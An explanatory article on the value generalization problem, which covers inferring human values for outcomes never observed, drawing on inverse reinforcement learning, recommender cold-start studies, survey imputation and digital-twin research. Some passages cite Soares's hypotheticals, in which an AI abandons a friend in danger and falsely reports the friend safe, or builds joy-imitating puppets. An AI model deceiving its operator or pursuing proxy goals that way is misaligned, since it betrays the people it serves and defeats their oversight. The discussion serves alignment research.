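# The value generalization problem: predicting human values for outcomes never seen before

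## What the problem is

The value generalization problem is how to predict what a person values in cases where the person has never shown it. It arises in artificial intelligence research because developers who want an AI to serve people's interests often have it learn those interests from what people do and say. This evidence covers only a small part of what anyone cares about. Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, named the problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). De Font-Reaulx first presented the paper at a 2023 workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

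In the paper's opening example, De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never found one there, and so has never run away from one or done anything else that would reveal this attitude. An AI with a complete recording of the philosopher's life would find nothing in it about scorpions. But the attitude is real, and a household robot ought to know about it before the first scorpion appears.

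De Font-Reaulx treats a value as a psychological fact about a person (readers may substitute "desire" or "preference") and writes it as a pair ⟨o, v⟩. The outcome o is a way things could turn out, whether or not it has ever happened, and v is a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. Because v depends on how the person *would* judge, people have values about things they have never thought of. The definition also assumes that there is a fact about how they would judge, which is easy to accept for scorpions and harder for very strange outcomes. The pairs for all the outcomes a person cares about make up a value function, V(o). The AI forms its own representation of this function, V′, and de Font-Reaulx assumes that it then acts to make V′ as high as possible. S is the part of V that the person's behaviour or statements have revealed.

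V rates how things are, which can differ from how they look. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use what it saves to make the operator's life nicer, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second option. Most people who knew the facts would not, and V is supposed to capture their informed judgement.

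Suppose now that the AI has got S exactly right. Take a man called Ben, and let the numbers be invented:

| Outcome | Has Ben revealed a value? | V | One candidate V′ | Another candidate V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna for dinner | yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A van Gogh exhibition in town | yes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A rise in taxes | yes | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| A scorpion in the bedroom | no | −80 | −80 | 2 |

Both candidates match everything Ben has revealed, so checking them against S can't tell them apart, even though one of them would have the robot leave the scorpion where it is. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how the ratings inside S relate to the ratings outside it. Ben can enlarge S by answering questions, but somebody has to think of each question first, and there are far too many outcomes to ask about each one.

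### Learning values from behaviour

De Font-Reaulx is mainly concerned with inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores situations and actions, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The inverse method starts from the behaviour. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe it as assuming that an "expert" behaves in the best possible way for some unknown reward function R, then looking for a function R̂ whose best behaviour is the same as the expert's, or close enough.

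If a commuter drives the slow coast road every morning, a reward function that counts only minutes fits that behaviour poorly. The algorithm drops that function and tries others, which might count the view or the motorway tolls. Either would fit, and so would a function that gives everything the same reward, since it makes every behaviour equally good. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. They list extra criteria, some based on entropy and some on Bayesian statistics, that researchers have added to choose among the functions that fit. These criteria are useful, but they don't replace further evidence about the commuter. Related methods that learn from choices between pairs of alternatives must also use a limited sample to infer a function that covers everything.

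This difficulty is generally called underdetermination, because many sets of values fit the same behaviour. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. He acts the same way in both cases because his choice depends on his beliefs as well as his values, and the AI can see neither.

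A partial remedy is what cognitive scientists call a Bayesian theory of mind. The AI starts with probabilities for what Ben might want and believe, then calculates how likely each combination was to produce the act. The conclusion depends mostly on what the AI already knows about Ben, as some made-up figures show. Suppose Ben would take this can nine times in ten if he wanted anchovies, and one time in twenty, by mistake, if he wanted tuna. If the AI starts out thinking he is equally likely to want either, then after seeing him take the can, it should put the chance of a mistake at about 5%. If it already knows that Ben hates anchovies, and so gives only a 1% chance to his wanting them today, it should put the chance of a mistake at about 85%.

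Suppose the AI reads every one of Ben's acts correctly, so it knows what he thinks of tuna, van Gogh and the latest tax rise. It still wouldn't know what he thinks of outcomes he never acted on. Some of these are ordinary, and others, like a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe, have never happened to anybody. Predicting his values for these outcomes is the generalization problem. Underdetermination is about what a given act shows, and better information about Ben's eyesight or the labels on the cans would reduce it. That information wouldn't help with outcomes he never acted on, such as the scorpion.

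The two problems overlap, because a misreading that makes no difference inside S can matter a lot outside it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, even when that means a longer wait. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. The patient's choices fit "wants things explained" and "wants a family doctor" equally well, but the two readings predict different choices once the patient needs a specialist.

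Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine language models on cases like this. They showed each model a series of choices in which a user always preferred an option that combined one moral value with one superficial feature, such as avoiding harm in formal language, over an option with a different value and the opposite feature, such as justice in informal language. Then they swapped the features and asked which option the user would choose. The models predicted that the user would follow the value in only 30% of cases. Forty examples helped no more than a handful did, and explicitly telling the models to generalize the value raised the figure to 33%. The models matched the values accurately when told which ones the options embodied, so they seem to have trouble inferring the value from the choices.

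It is easy to read too much into the 30% figure. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and the researchers made the value and the feature coincide perfectly, which seldom happens in life. The user's choices therefore can't show which prediction is correct, and Ashkinaze and colleagues grant that the value is not always the reasonable basis for a prediction. The experiment measures which prediction a model tends to make when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Every learner has some such tendency, and it determines the learner's answers outside S.

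### Why the variety of human values matters

How far an AI can generalize from S depends on what V is like. Suppose people valued every outcome by the pleasure it brings minus the pain, so that V(o) = pleasure(o) − pain(o). A modest number of observations would be enough to establish this rule. The AI would still have to predict how much pleasure and pain a new thing causes, and might get that wrong, but it would have nothing more to learn about Ben's values. If it predicted that a scorpion would bring Ben more pain than pleasure, it could conclude that he doesn't want one.

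Human values have no obvious common denominator. De Font-Reaulx gives a deliberately varied list that includes burgers, fast cars, freedom of speech, a Liverpool goal, the survival of the tiger, a proof of Fermat's last theorem and a steady supply of HBO series. Knowing exactly how much someone likes burgers does not help an AI predict how much they would mind the extinction of the tiger, so each value of this kind seems to need its own evidence.

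The paper supports its claim that human values are complex by citing *Fake Utility Functions*, a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. The post criticizes people who believe they have found a very simple utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) that would make a superintelligent machine safe. Yudkowsky answers that a utility function can have any number of terms, and that human values have "high Kolmogorov complexity", meaning that no short program would generate them. His main example is love within families. A mother's love for her daughter does not depend on working out that it serves some further end, and it is not a by-product of the love between husband and wife either. Yudkowsky thinks people have many such attachments, and that a machine that respected all but one of them could still produce a terrible world, such as one where people get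 everything they want except control over their own lives.

The post also contains a useful test for anyone who proposes a single principle behind all value. If someone claims that all value is complexity, they can be asked about mothers and daughters. They might reply that a machine that values complexity will notice how complex the relationship is and encourage it. But this recommends complexity because it leads to love, which suggests that they value love. Few people will argue, as the theory requires, that a mother's love is worth having only because it adds complexity, and would be worth less if it were simpler.

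Yudkowsky's argument is limited as evidence because it relies on examples and an appeal to evolutionary psychology, and does not measure how many independent values people have. A long list of things people care about shows variety on the surface, but the items may be related. De Font-Reaulx reports that AI safety researchers widely take the complexity of human values for granted, but argues that a rational structure connects those values.

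The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection in the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*. He pointed out that most utilitarians hold that happiness is what is good for people, not that it is all people aim at, so a catalogue of human desires does not refute them. Yudkowsky replied by asking why someone who has thought about it and rejects a life of pleasant illusion should accept being told that happiness is all that is good for them. Value generalization does not require settling this dispute, because V records what a person values. Even if Ord is right about what is good for Ben, an AI trying to learn V still has to predict all the different things Ben values.

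### Predicting values and acting on them

An AI with an accurate V′ may not act on it. De Font-Reaulx assumes that the AI maximizes V′ and asks only whether V′ is right. Soares explains why this is a large assumption. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, and people know this but still use contraceptives without embarrassment. Similarly, a machine could understand what its makers intended and have no motive to do it.

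An AI could let the scorpion into Ben's bedroom for two different reasons. One AI correctly predicts that Ben will be horrified, but lets it in because its goals have nothing to do with him. Another has Ben's good as its only goal, but lets it in because it wrongly predicts that he will be indifferent. Only the second AI has failed at value generalization in de Font-Reaulx's sense, and a better motive would not have prevented its mistake.

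Other researchers use nearly the same phrase for other things. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use it for the side effects that training has on a model's own conduct. They took 66 values from the AI company Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. They then trained four open models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how each round of training shifted the model's adherence to the rest. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these shifts (a rank correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity patterns as it applied the two values predicted them better (0.45). These results describe how a model behaves after training and leave open how well it can tell what Ben wants.

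The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, writing in 2026, uses "value generalisation" to mean that an AI has to both extend human values to situations nobody has encountered and adopt the extended values as its own goals. He is especially concerned with what he calls model splintering, where the concepts people used to state a goal no longer fit the world.

### An earlier version of the problem

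Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, described much of the value generalization problem in 2015, though not by that name. In his slightly different setting, programmers give a system examples of outcomes labeled by how good they are, and the system works out a general rule. Soares recalls an old parable about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden in woodland. It did very well, even on pictures its makers had held back for testing, but failed on new ones. Its makers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, so the program had learned to recognize brightness instead of tanks.

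A system can make the corresponding mistake about values. Suppose the examples include happy people, rated high, and people suffering to no purpose, rated low. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming their happiness are very valuable, and a system with that rule might build animatronic puppets that imitate joy. Nobody labelled such puppets worthless, because nobody realized they needed to. In the later notation, V′ matches V on S but is wildly wrong about puppets. Soares adds that testing is a weak safeguard, because programmers who forgot a dimension of value when choosing the examples will probably forget it again when designing the tests.

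Soares wanted a system that could identify which features of an outcome its examples leave untested, and ask about them. His paper offers no method for this and calls it an open problem, partly because a system might spend weeks asking about wind and altitude before asking whether the happy figures need brains. Eleven years later, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues knew of no proposal that addressed the whole value learning problem, only of work on parts of it.

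## Predicting from precedent, and what happens when there is none

An AI that has to predict values outside S can start from precedents, which are recorded reactions to the same outcome or a similar one, by the same person or by others. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Spotify, which can predict that a listener will enjoy a band they have never heard, based on what they already play and how tastes go together across its millions of users. De Font-Reaulx grants that statistical methods work well for music, but argues that they are bound to fail for outcomes with no prior instances, since there is nothing to generalize from. Whether that is right depends on how the methods work.

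### How a recommender predicts a rating

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the past behaviour of all users and needs no description of the items. The simplest version finds people who liked the same films as a user and recommends other films they liked. A more accurate version, matrix factorization, became popular through the Netflix Prize, a contest launched in 2006 to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released more than 100 million ratings of one to five stars from over 480,000 customers, covering 17,770 films. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, point out that 99% of the possible ratings were missing because a typical customer rates only a small part of the catalogue.

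Matrix factorization fills in the missing ratings with a formula that Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, build up from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + b(user) + b(item) + q(item) · p(user)

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The user's offset, b(user), is how far their ratings typically are above or below that average, and b(item) is the same for the film. The last term measures how well the film matches the user's tastes. Each film has a list of numbers, q, for how much it has of certain qualities, called factors, and each user has a list, p, for how much they like those qualities. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. No one specifies the factors in advance. The system searches for the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, with a penalty on large numbers so that a few ratings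 don't have too much influence. On the Netflix data, the first factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious films with strong female leads.

Koren and colleagues use the example of predicting how Joe will rate *Titanic*. The average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and Joe is a critical viewer who tends to give 0.3 less. Before accounting for how well the film matches Joe's taste, the forecast is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. Suppose the match depends on two factors, romance and spectacle, with invented numbers. *Titanic* has 1.0 of romance and 0.5 of spectacle, while Joe's taste is −0.6 for romance and 0.4 for spectacle. The match is (1.0 × −0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = −0.4, which lowers the forecast to 3.5 stars.

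### An item nobody has rated

The system learns about *Titanic* only from people's ratings of it. Koren and Bell's simple method estimates a film's offset by adding up how far each of its ratings lies above μ, then dividing by the number of ratings plus a constant, which they set at 25 for Netflix. If five people have rated a film and each gave it one star more than the average, its offset is 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17. If 5,600 people did the same (the average number of ratings for a Netflix film), the offset is almost exactly 1. If nobody has rated it, the offset is 0 ÷ 25, or 0. An unrated film's factors also stay at their starting values, at or close to zero, because the system adjusts factors by comparing its predictions with actual ratings.

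The system therefore forecasts that Joe would give any unrated film 3.7 − 0.3 + 0 + 0 = 3.4 stars. This does little harm when the items are films. But suppose a similar system covered outcomes in general, and its users rated the ones they had lived through. It would forecast 3.4 stars from Joe for both a cure for all dementia and a pandemic that kills half of humanity, because nobody has lived through either. Its designers could choose a more cautious default, but that would lower the forecast for the cure as well.

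Recommender researchers call this the cold-start problem. Rogers, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping the Index Open*, measured it on a public collection of film ratings. They picked 742 of the 3,706 films at random and removed all their ratings from the training data. They then measured the share of films users had watched that appeared among a system's top 20 suggestions. With matrix factorization, this share was 27.6% for films with ratings in the training data and 3.1% for films without any. Ranking the films without ratings at random would have given 2.7%.

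The first two percentages are not directly comparable, because the system picked its 20 from 2,964 films with a history but from only 742 without one. Adjusting for this makes the contrast larger. A random order would have found less than 1% of the films with a history. Matrix factorization did roughly forty times better than that, and about as well as chance on the films without a history.

### Predicting from a description

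The standard solution is to describe each item and predict from the description. Koren and colleagues noted in 2009 that this approach, called content filtering, works better for new products. Their example is the Music Genome Project, used by the internet radio service Pandora, in which trained analysts score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics.

A new song has no listeners yet, but the system can use its tempo and instruments to predict Joe's rating. Suppose the system has learned from Joe's history that acoustic guitar adds 0.6 stars, a slow tempo adds 0.3 and heavy distortion subtracts 0.8. It can then forecast 3.4 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 4.3 stars for a slow acoustic song that nobody has rated. This works because Joe has heard guitars in both slow and fast songs, and slow songs both with and without guitars, so the system can estimate each feature's effect separately and add those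 effects together for a new combination.

Rogers and colleagues got a large improvement from this repair. A system that used written descriptions of the films found 17.2% of the relevant films that had no history, and 19.5% with a different method of encoding the text. Suggesting the films whose descriptions were closest to that of the last film the user had watched found only 5.8%, so it helps to learn which features people care about. But the description-based system found just 11.3% of the relevant films that had a history, far fewer than matrix factorization. People evidently react to things about a film that its description leaves out but other viewers' ratings reflect.

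There are many other repairs. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2025), in *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, reviewed 220 papers and sorted them by the source of the extra information: descriptions of the items, networks of relations between users and items, records from another domain, or the general knowledge of a language model. Each source connects the new item to something that already has a record. Language models help because they were trained on a great deal of text about films and books, but they don't make histories unnecessary. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAILRec*, built a recommender that combines a language model with matrix factorization. Its lead over rival systems was greater where histories were rich, and its predictions still depended heavily on the text where there was little history.

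### Two features that always occurred together

A description can include every relevant feature and still leave the prediction open. Consider Nora, a vegetarian who rates her dinners and always gives a dish with meat exactly one star less than a similar dish without it. Her system records two features of each dish, whether it contains meat and whether an animal died for it, and predicts

stars lost = w₁ × (contains meat) + w₂ × (an animal died for it)

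where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. In all the dinners Nora has rated, the two features were either both present or both absent. The system therefore reproduces her ratings perfectly as long as w₁ + w₂ = 1. Then a restaurant offers her a burger of cultivated meat, which its makers grew from animal cells without killing an animal.

| w₁ (meat) | w₂ (animal died) | Lentil soup | Beef stew | Cultivated burger |
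|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The last three columns give the predicted loss in stars. All four pairs of weights give the same loss for the soup and the same loss for the stew, but their predictions for the burger differ by up to three stars. A million more dinners of the old kind would not help, because the system could learn from them only that the weights add up to 1. Other people's dinners wouldn't help either if the two features went together for them too.

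In practice the system still returns a single number. The usual penalty on large weights adds up their squares, which favours an even split because 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than 1² + 0². The system would therefore predict that Nora takes off about half a star, but nothing in her record supports that figure. She may take off nothing if she objects to killing animals, or the full star if meat disgusts her. To predict which, the system needs a case that separates the two features, an answer from Nora, or some knowledge of why she is a vegetarian.

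### Survey questions that nobody has asked

Film ratings are a narrow sample of what people value. The General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions and habits since 1972, is much broader, but it has many gaps because no survey can ask every question every time. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) tested how well a model can fill these gaps. The current version of the paper uses the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions, with each answer reduced to one of two options, such as agree or disagree.

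Like matrix factorization, their model represents each respondent by a list of numbers learned from that person's answers. It has another list for the year of the survey. Kim and Lee get each question's numbers by passing its wording through a language model, so even a question with no recorded answers can be represented. They gave their model three tasks, each time hiding about a tenth of the data and predicting it from the rest.

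In the first task, they hid individual answers, as if a respondent had skipped a question that others answered in the same year. In the second, which they call retrodiction, they hid all the answers to a question from one year but kept those from other years. In the third, they removed a question from every year, so the model had no answers to it to learn from.

| What the model had to predict | AUC | Population estimates within 5 points |
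|---|---|---|
| Individual missing answers | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| A year in which the question was not asked | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| A question never asked | 0.701 | 17.5% |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen "agree" answer a higher probability of agreement than a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The last column shows how often the model's estimate of the share of people who agree came within five percentage points of the survey's figure. In their abstract, Kim and Lee call the performance on questions never asked "modest". Only 34.3% of the estimates for those questions came within even ten points of the survey's figure.

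The model did surprisingly well with very little precedent. Its estimates for a missing year were nearly as good when the closest year on record was eight or more years away as when it was adjacent. For questions that appeared only once in the training data, the average error in the population estimate was about five points. The survey began asking whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry only in the 2000s, but the model reconstructed a gradual rise in support that closely follows polls by other organizations going back to 1992. Accuracy falls most when the model goes from having one year of answers to a question to having none.

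Another of Kim and Lee's tests suggests why. When they shuffled the respondents' lists of numbers in the retrodiction task, so that the model in effect had the wrong person's opinions, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720. That was still slightly higher than the 0.701 the model scored when it had the right person's opinions but nobody had answered the question. Knowing how the public has answered a question helps about as much here as knowing the respondent's other opinions. In the film formula, an item's offset carries this kind of information about the public's answers, which doesn't exist for a question nobody has been asked.

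A better language model might narrow the gap. Kim and Lee compared three, which scored 0.573, 0.661 and 0.701. The largest did best, and all three are small and old by the standards of late 2026. But Kim and Lee also prompted GPT-4o, a far larger model, with ten of a person's related answers, and it did only about as well as theirs on unasked questions. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave 14 newer models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and asked for the probability of each answer to a workplace survey. All 14 predicted each employee's answers worse than the frequencies of other people's answers to the same question did.

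The figure of 0.701 may also overstate how well the model would do on new outcomes. Kim and Lee removed questions at random, so related questions usually stayed in the training data. They say they haven't tested topics the survey has never covered, such as attitudes to K-pop. A question about a new kind of abortion law is still about a familiar topic, and it is hard to tell from these results how the model would do on an unfamiliar one.

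### New combinations and new features

Hiding old films or questions at random makes them look newer than they are. A stricter test is to train a system on everything up to a certain date and then ask it about things that appeared later. *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (Peng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this with seven datasets, ranging from beauty products to posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. The paper mainly studies TIGER, which turns each item's description into a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and recommends an item by generating its codes one after another.

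On one of the Weibo datasets, TIGER had a correct item among its top 20 in 76% of cases when the items were old and in 0.3% when they were new. It did no better than 0.3% on new items in any of the seven datasets. A more conventional system reached 5.7% on cosmetics but also did badly on most of the other datasets.

TIGER's few successes were mostly with new items that shared several codes with old ones. On the same Weibo data, it found 1.4% of the new items whose first three codes had already occurred together in training, compared with 0.09% of new items overall. On every dataset, it found none of the items that had a code absent from the training data. Part of this failure is specific to TIGER, which has to generate all of an item's codes and was not trained on the unfamiliar ones. A variant that scored a ready-made list of candidates found some of these items, though only 0.27% of them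 on sports goods.

*DREAM* (2026) reports a more effective remedy for such systems, which is to edit a new item's codes to resemble those the system has already learned. On beauty products, this raised the share of new items found in the top ten from 0.05% to 3.5%, but made the system somewhat less accurate on old ones. Giving a new lipstick codes like those of similar lipsticks makes sense, because people will probably react to it in much the same way. But the same method would treat Nora's cultivated burger as beef and discard the fact that it is cultivated, which may be the one fact about it that matters to her.

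An outcome can thus be new in two ways. It may be a new combination of features that people have already reacted to separately, like the slow acoustic song, or a flood in a town that has never had one. Precedent can handle these combinations reasonably well, and handles them better when the record is more varied. Alternatively, the feature that decides how someone would judge the outcome may be new, or may never have occurred without the same other features. A feature that no past outcome had was 0 in every recorded case, so its weight was always multiplied by 0 and had no effect on the fit. The penalty on large weights then sets that weight to 0, and the system predicts that people will feel about the new outcome as they felt about the old ones it otherwise resembles.

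De Font-Reaulx claims that statistical methods "necessarily" fail without prior instances. This is too strong if an instance has to be the same outcome, since services recommend, with some success, songs that a listener has never heard. The claim holds when no past case shows how the decisive feature affects what a person values. The decisive feature also varies from person to person. A diner who cares only about taste has eaten plenty of burgers, so the cultivated-meat burger is nothing new to him, while for Nora it may be the first dish of its kind. An AI can't tell from a list of past dinners which kind of diner it is dealing with, because that depends on how much the diner cares about each feature, which is what the AI is trying to learn.

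## Why other people's records say little about one person's situation

Even when many people have already reacted to an outcome, it can be hard to predict how someone else will value it, because their circumstances differ. De Font-Reaulx argues that most human values are "highly contextual". Statistics can pick up broad links, such as the one between a high income and preferring opera to country music. But an AI would have to predict how people value many outcomes that arise in a highly personal context, where de Font-Reaulx sees little reason to rely on precedents from the population.

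Suppose Ben gets a job offer in another city. Millions of people have moved for work, so there are many precedents. But whether Ben would welcome the move depends on things like whether he has children at school, whether his partner would have to give up a job, and whether his father needs looking after. The obvious way to predict his reaction is to find people who match him on every relevant point and see how they felt about moving.

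### How precedents thin out

Every yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of possible combinations. With 17 circumstances there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations, so a survey of 100,000 people can't include someone with each one. If each respondent were equally likely to have any combination, about 47% of the combinations would have no respondents, and an average of 0.76 respondents would match Ben. With 33 circumstances there are 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, combinations, more than the number of people alive.

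A single person who matched Ben would be weak evidence of how he would feel, since two people in the same circumstances can feel differently. A survey needs roughly 100 people like Ben to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share of them would welcome the move. Surveying that many for every combination of 17 yes-or-no circumstances would take about 13 million respondents.

Real populations are less evenly spread. Many combinations of circumstances almost never occur, such as being 20 and having grandchildren, so the common ones contain far more people than average. This helps an AI predict for people whose lives follow a common pattern, but it leaves even fewer matches for everyone else. The AI could also find more matches for Ben by ignoring circumstances that make no difference to him, but it would need to know which ones those are.

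### When circumstances add up

Statisticians rarely look for exact matches. They often assume instead that each circumstance raises or lowers the value by a fixed amount, whatever the other circumstances are:

V(move) = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Each x is 1 if the circumstance is present and 0 if not, each w is the amount that circumstance adds, and c is the starting value. The model has to learn 18 numbers instead of 131,072. Everyone with a child at school helps to estimate the weight for that circumstance, however much they differ from Ben in other ways. The model can then make a prediction for a combination of circumstances that nobody in the survey had, as a recommender can for a new song. Going from 17 circumstances to 33 adds only 16 numbers.

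The assumption fails when one circumstance changes the effect of another, which statisticians call an interaction. Medical treatment provides a clear case. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review article, cites a survey in which most seriously ill patients would not choose treatment if they would survive with severe functional or cognitive impairment. Suppose one such patient rates a treatment as follows, in invented numbers:

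| | A few more months | Many more years |
|---|---|---|
| Mind intact | 2 | 8 |
| Severe cognitive impairment | −2 | −8 |

An additive model fitted to every case except the bottom right one would estimate that the extra years add 6 and the impairment subtracts 4. It would predict 2 + 6 − 4 = 4 for many years with severe impairment, and so recommend a treatment that this patient would hate. Extra years are good for this patient without severe impairment and bad with it, so no single weight for them can be right.

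A statistician can repair this by adding a term for every pair of circumstances. The 17 circumstances form 136 pairs, which brings the total to 154 numbers, and adding every group of three brings it to 834. A survey of 100,000 people is usually enough to estimate that many, provided each pair and group of three occurs in enough of them. The number of possible combinations therefore doesn't by itself make statistical estimation impossible. De Font-Reaulx's argument also needs values to depend on larger and rarer groups of circumstances. If any combination of any size might matter, the model again has 131,072 unknown numbers.

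Even if a model has all the right terms, its weights are averages. They describe how much a sick father usually counts against moving, but Ben may be unusually close to his father or may not have spoken to him for years. The AI needs Ben's own record to learn his weights.

### Adding the person's own record

A digital twin is a language model given one person's data and prompted to answer as that person would. It combines what the model has learned about people in general with what the person has said before. If 500 of Ben's answers were enough to predict the next one, it would matter much less that precedents become scarce.

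*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies that tested this, with 164 outcomes to predict. The participants came from the *Twin-2K-500* panel (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a group of 2,058 Americans who had already spent about two and a half hours each answering over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices.

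For the new studies, 1,784 of these people answered questions on topics such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and whether they would share a misleading article. Many of the questions and materials were new, so the model could not have been trained on their results. Each twin then answered the same questions, using a prompt that contained about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers. The main results come from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

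Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the person's answer and the twin's answer divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across participants between people's answers and their twins' answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
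|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Nearly all of the twins' accuracy came from knowing how people in general tend to answer. Adding a person's full record raised accuracy by 0.014 over that general knowledge, and by only 0.002 over what the model achieved with age, sex, income, party and the other demographic facts. The 0.002 difference is small enough to be chance. Random answers score as high as 0.629 because the ends of a scale limit how far off an answer can be.

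The correlation improved more than accuracy did. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographic facts might answer 3 for both people, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the second pair shows that one person feels less in control than the other. For one real outcome, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

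Safe guesses near the middle score well on accuracy, and the twins made many of them. Their answers varied less than the human answers did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Correlation depends on how people's answers differ, not on the level of those answers, so it is the better measure of what the model has learned about Ben in particular. It isn't quite zero even for a model with no information about the person, because some participants saw different versions of a question. An AI acting for Ben also needs to predict the level. Knowing that Ben would mind a move more than most people is little use if the AI can't predict whether he would mind it enough to turn down the job.

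A correlation of 0.197 is weak. The twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the variation between people, and Peng and colleagues compare the correlation to the one between height and intelligence. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the panel's data, but none did better overall than plain GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached 0.232.

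Part of the difficulty comes from the data. Peng and colleagues also trained a separate conventional statistical model for each outcome. Unlike the twins, these models were trained on other participants' answers to the question being predicted, and they also had each person's full record. Even with both kinds of information and 650 people in the training data, their average correlation was below 0.29, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict values from records alone. Some of the shortfall is noise that no predictor can remove, because people don't answer the same question the same way every time.

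### Twins that are too sensible

The twins' errors were also all in the same direction. They answered factual questions almost perfectly where the people they represented made mistakes, and they were more likely to choose the textbook rational option, a pattern Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. For example, adding a third option to a choice between two products often changes which of the first two people prefer, but the twins did not show this effect.

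People tend to stay with whatever option someone has preselected for them. The twins showed a strong tendency to do this in a classic published experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included the classic result. If so, a twin can respond like a person on a well-known test because the findings were in that data.

An error of this kind can matter a great deal in medicine. Toubia and colleagues asked their panel about a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but has a 5% chance of killing the person who takes it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins, so the twins were wrong about at least two people in five. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave the same task to twins built on five other models, and between 0.2% and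 9.4% refused, depending on the model. A prediction of how Ben would judge the vaccine has to include the mistakes he would make, and a doctor may think refusing is one of them.

### Why other studies report better results

Toubia and colleagues' first test of the twins seemed much more encouraging. They held back the answers to a set of well-known experiments and a pricing survey, and the twins predicted them with 71.7% accuracy. When the participants took the same tests again some weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins were 88% as accurate as the people themselves. But random answers scored 59.2%, which is 72% of the human figure, and the researchers did not test twins that had only demographic facts. The raw accuracy is a little lower than in the later Columbia study, and the result looked better mainly because of what the researchers compared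 it with.

Stronger evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised using Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and played games for real money. The model then had to pick the exact answer each person had given to 150 questions from the survey.

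Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, and demographic facts raised this only to 60.4%. Accuracy was 69.4% with the interview and 72.8% with the interview plus the person's other survey answers. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency. Park and colleagues also repeated one of the Columbia comparisons and got the opposite result. Their best simulations agreed with the real person (73%) more often than with a simulation that knew nothing about the person (64%).

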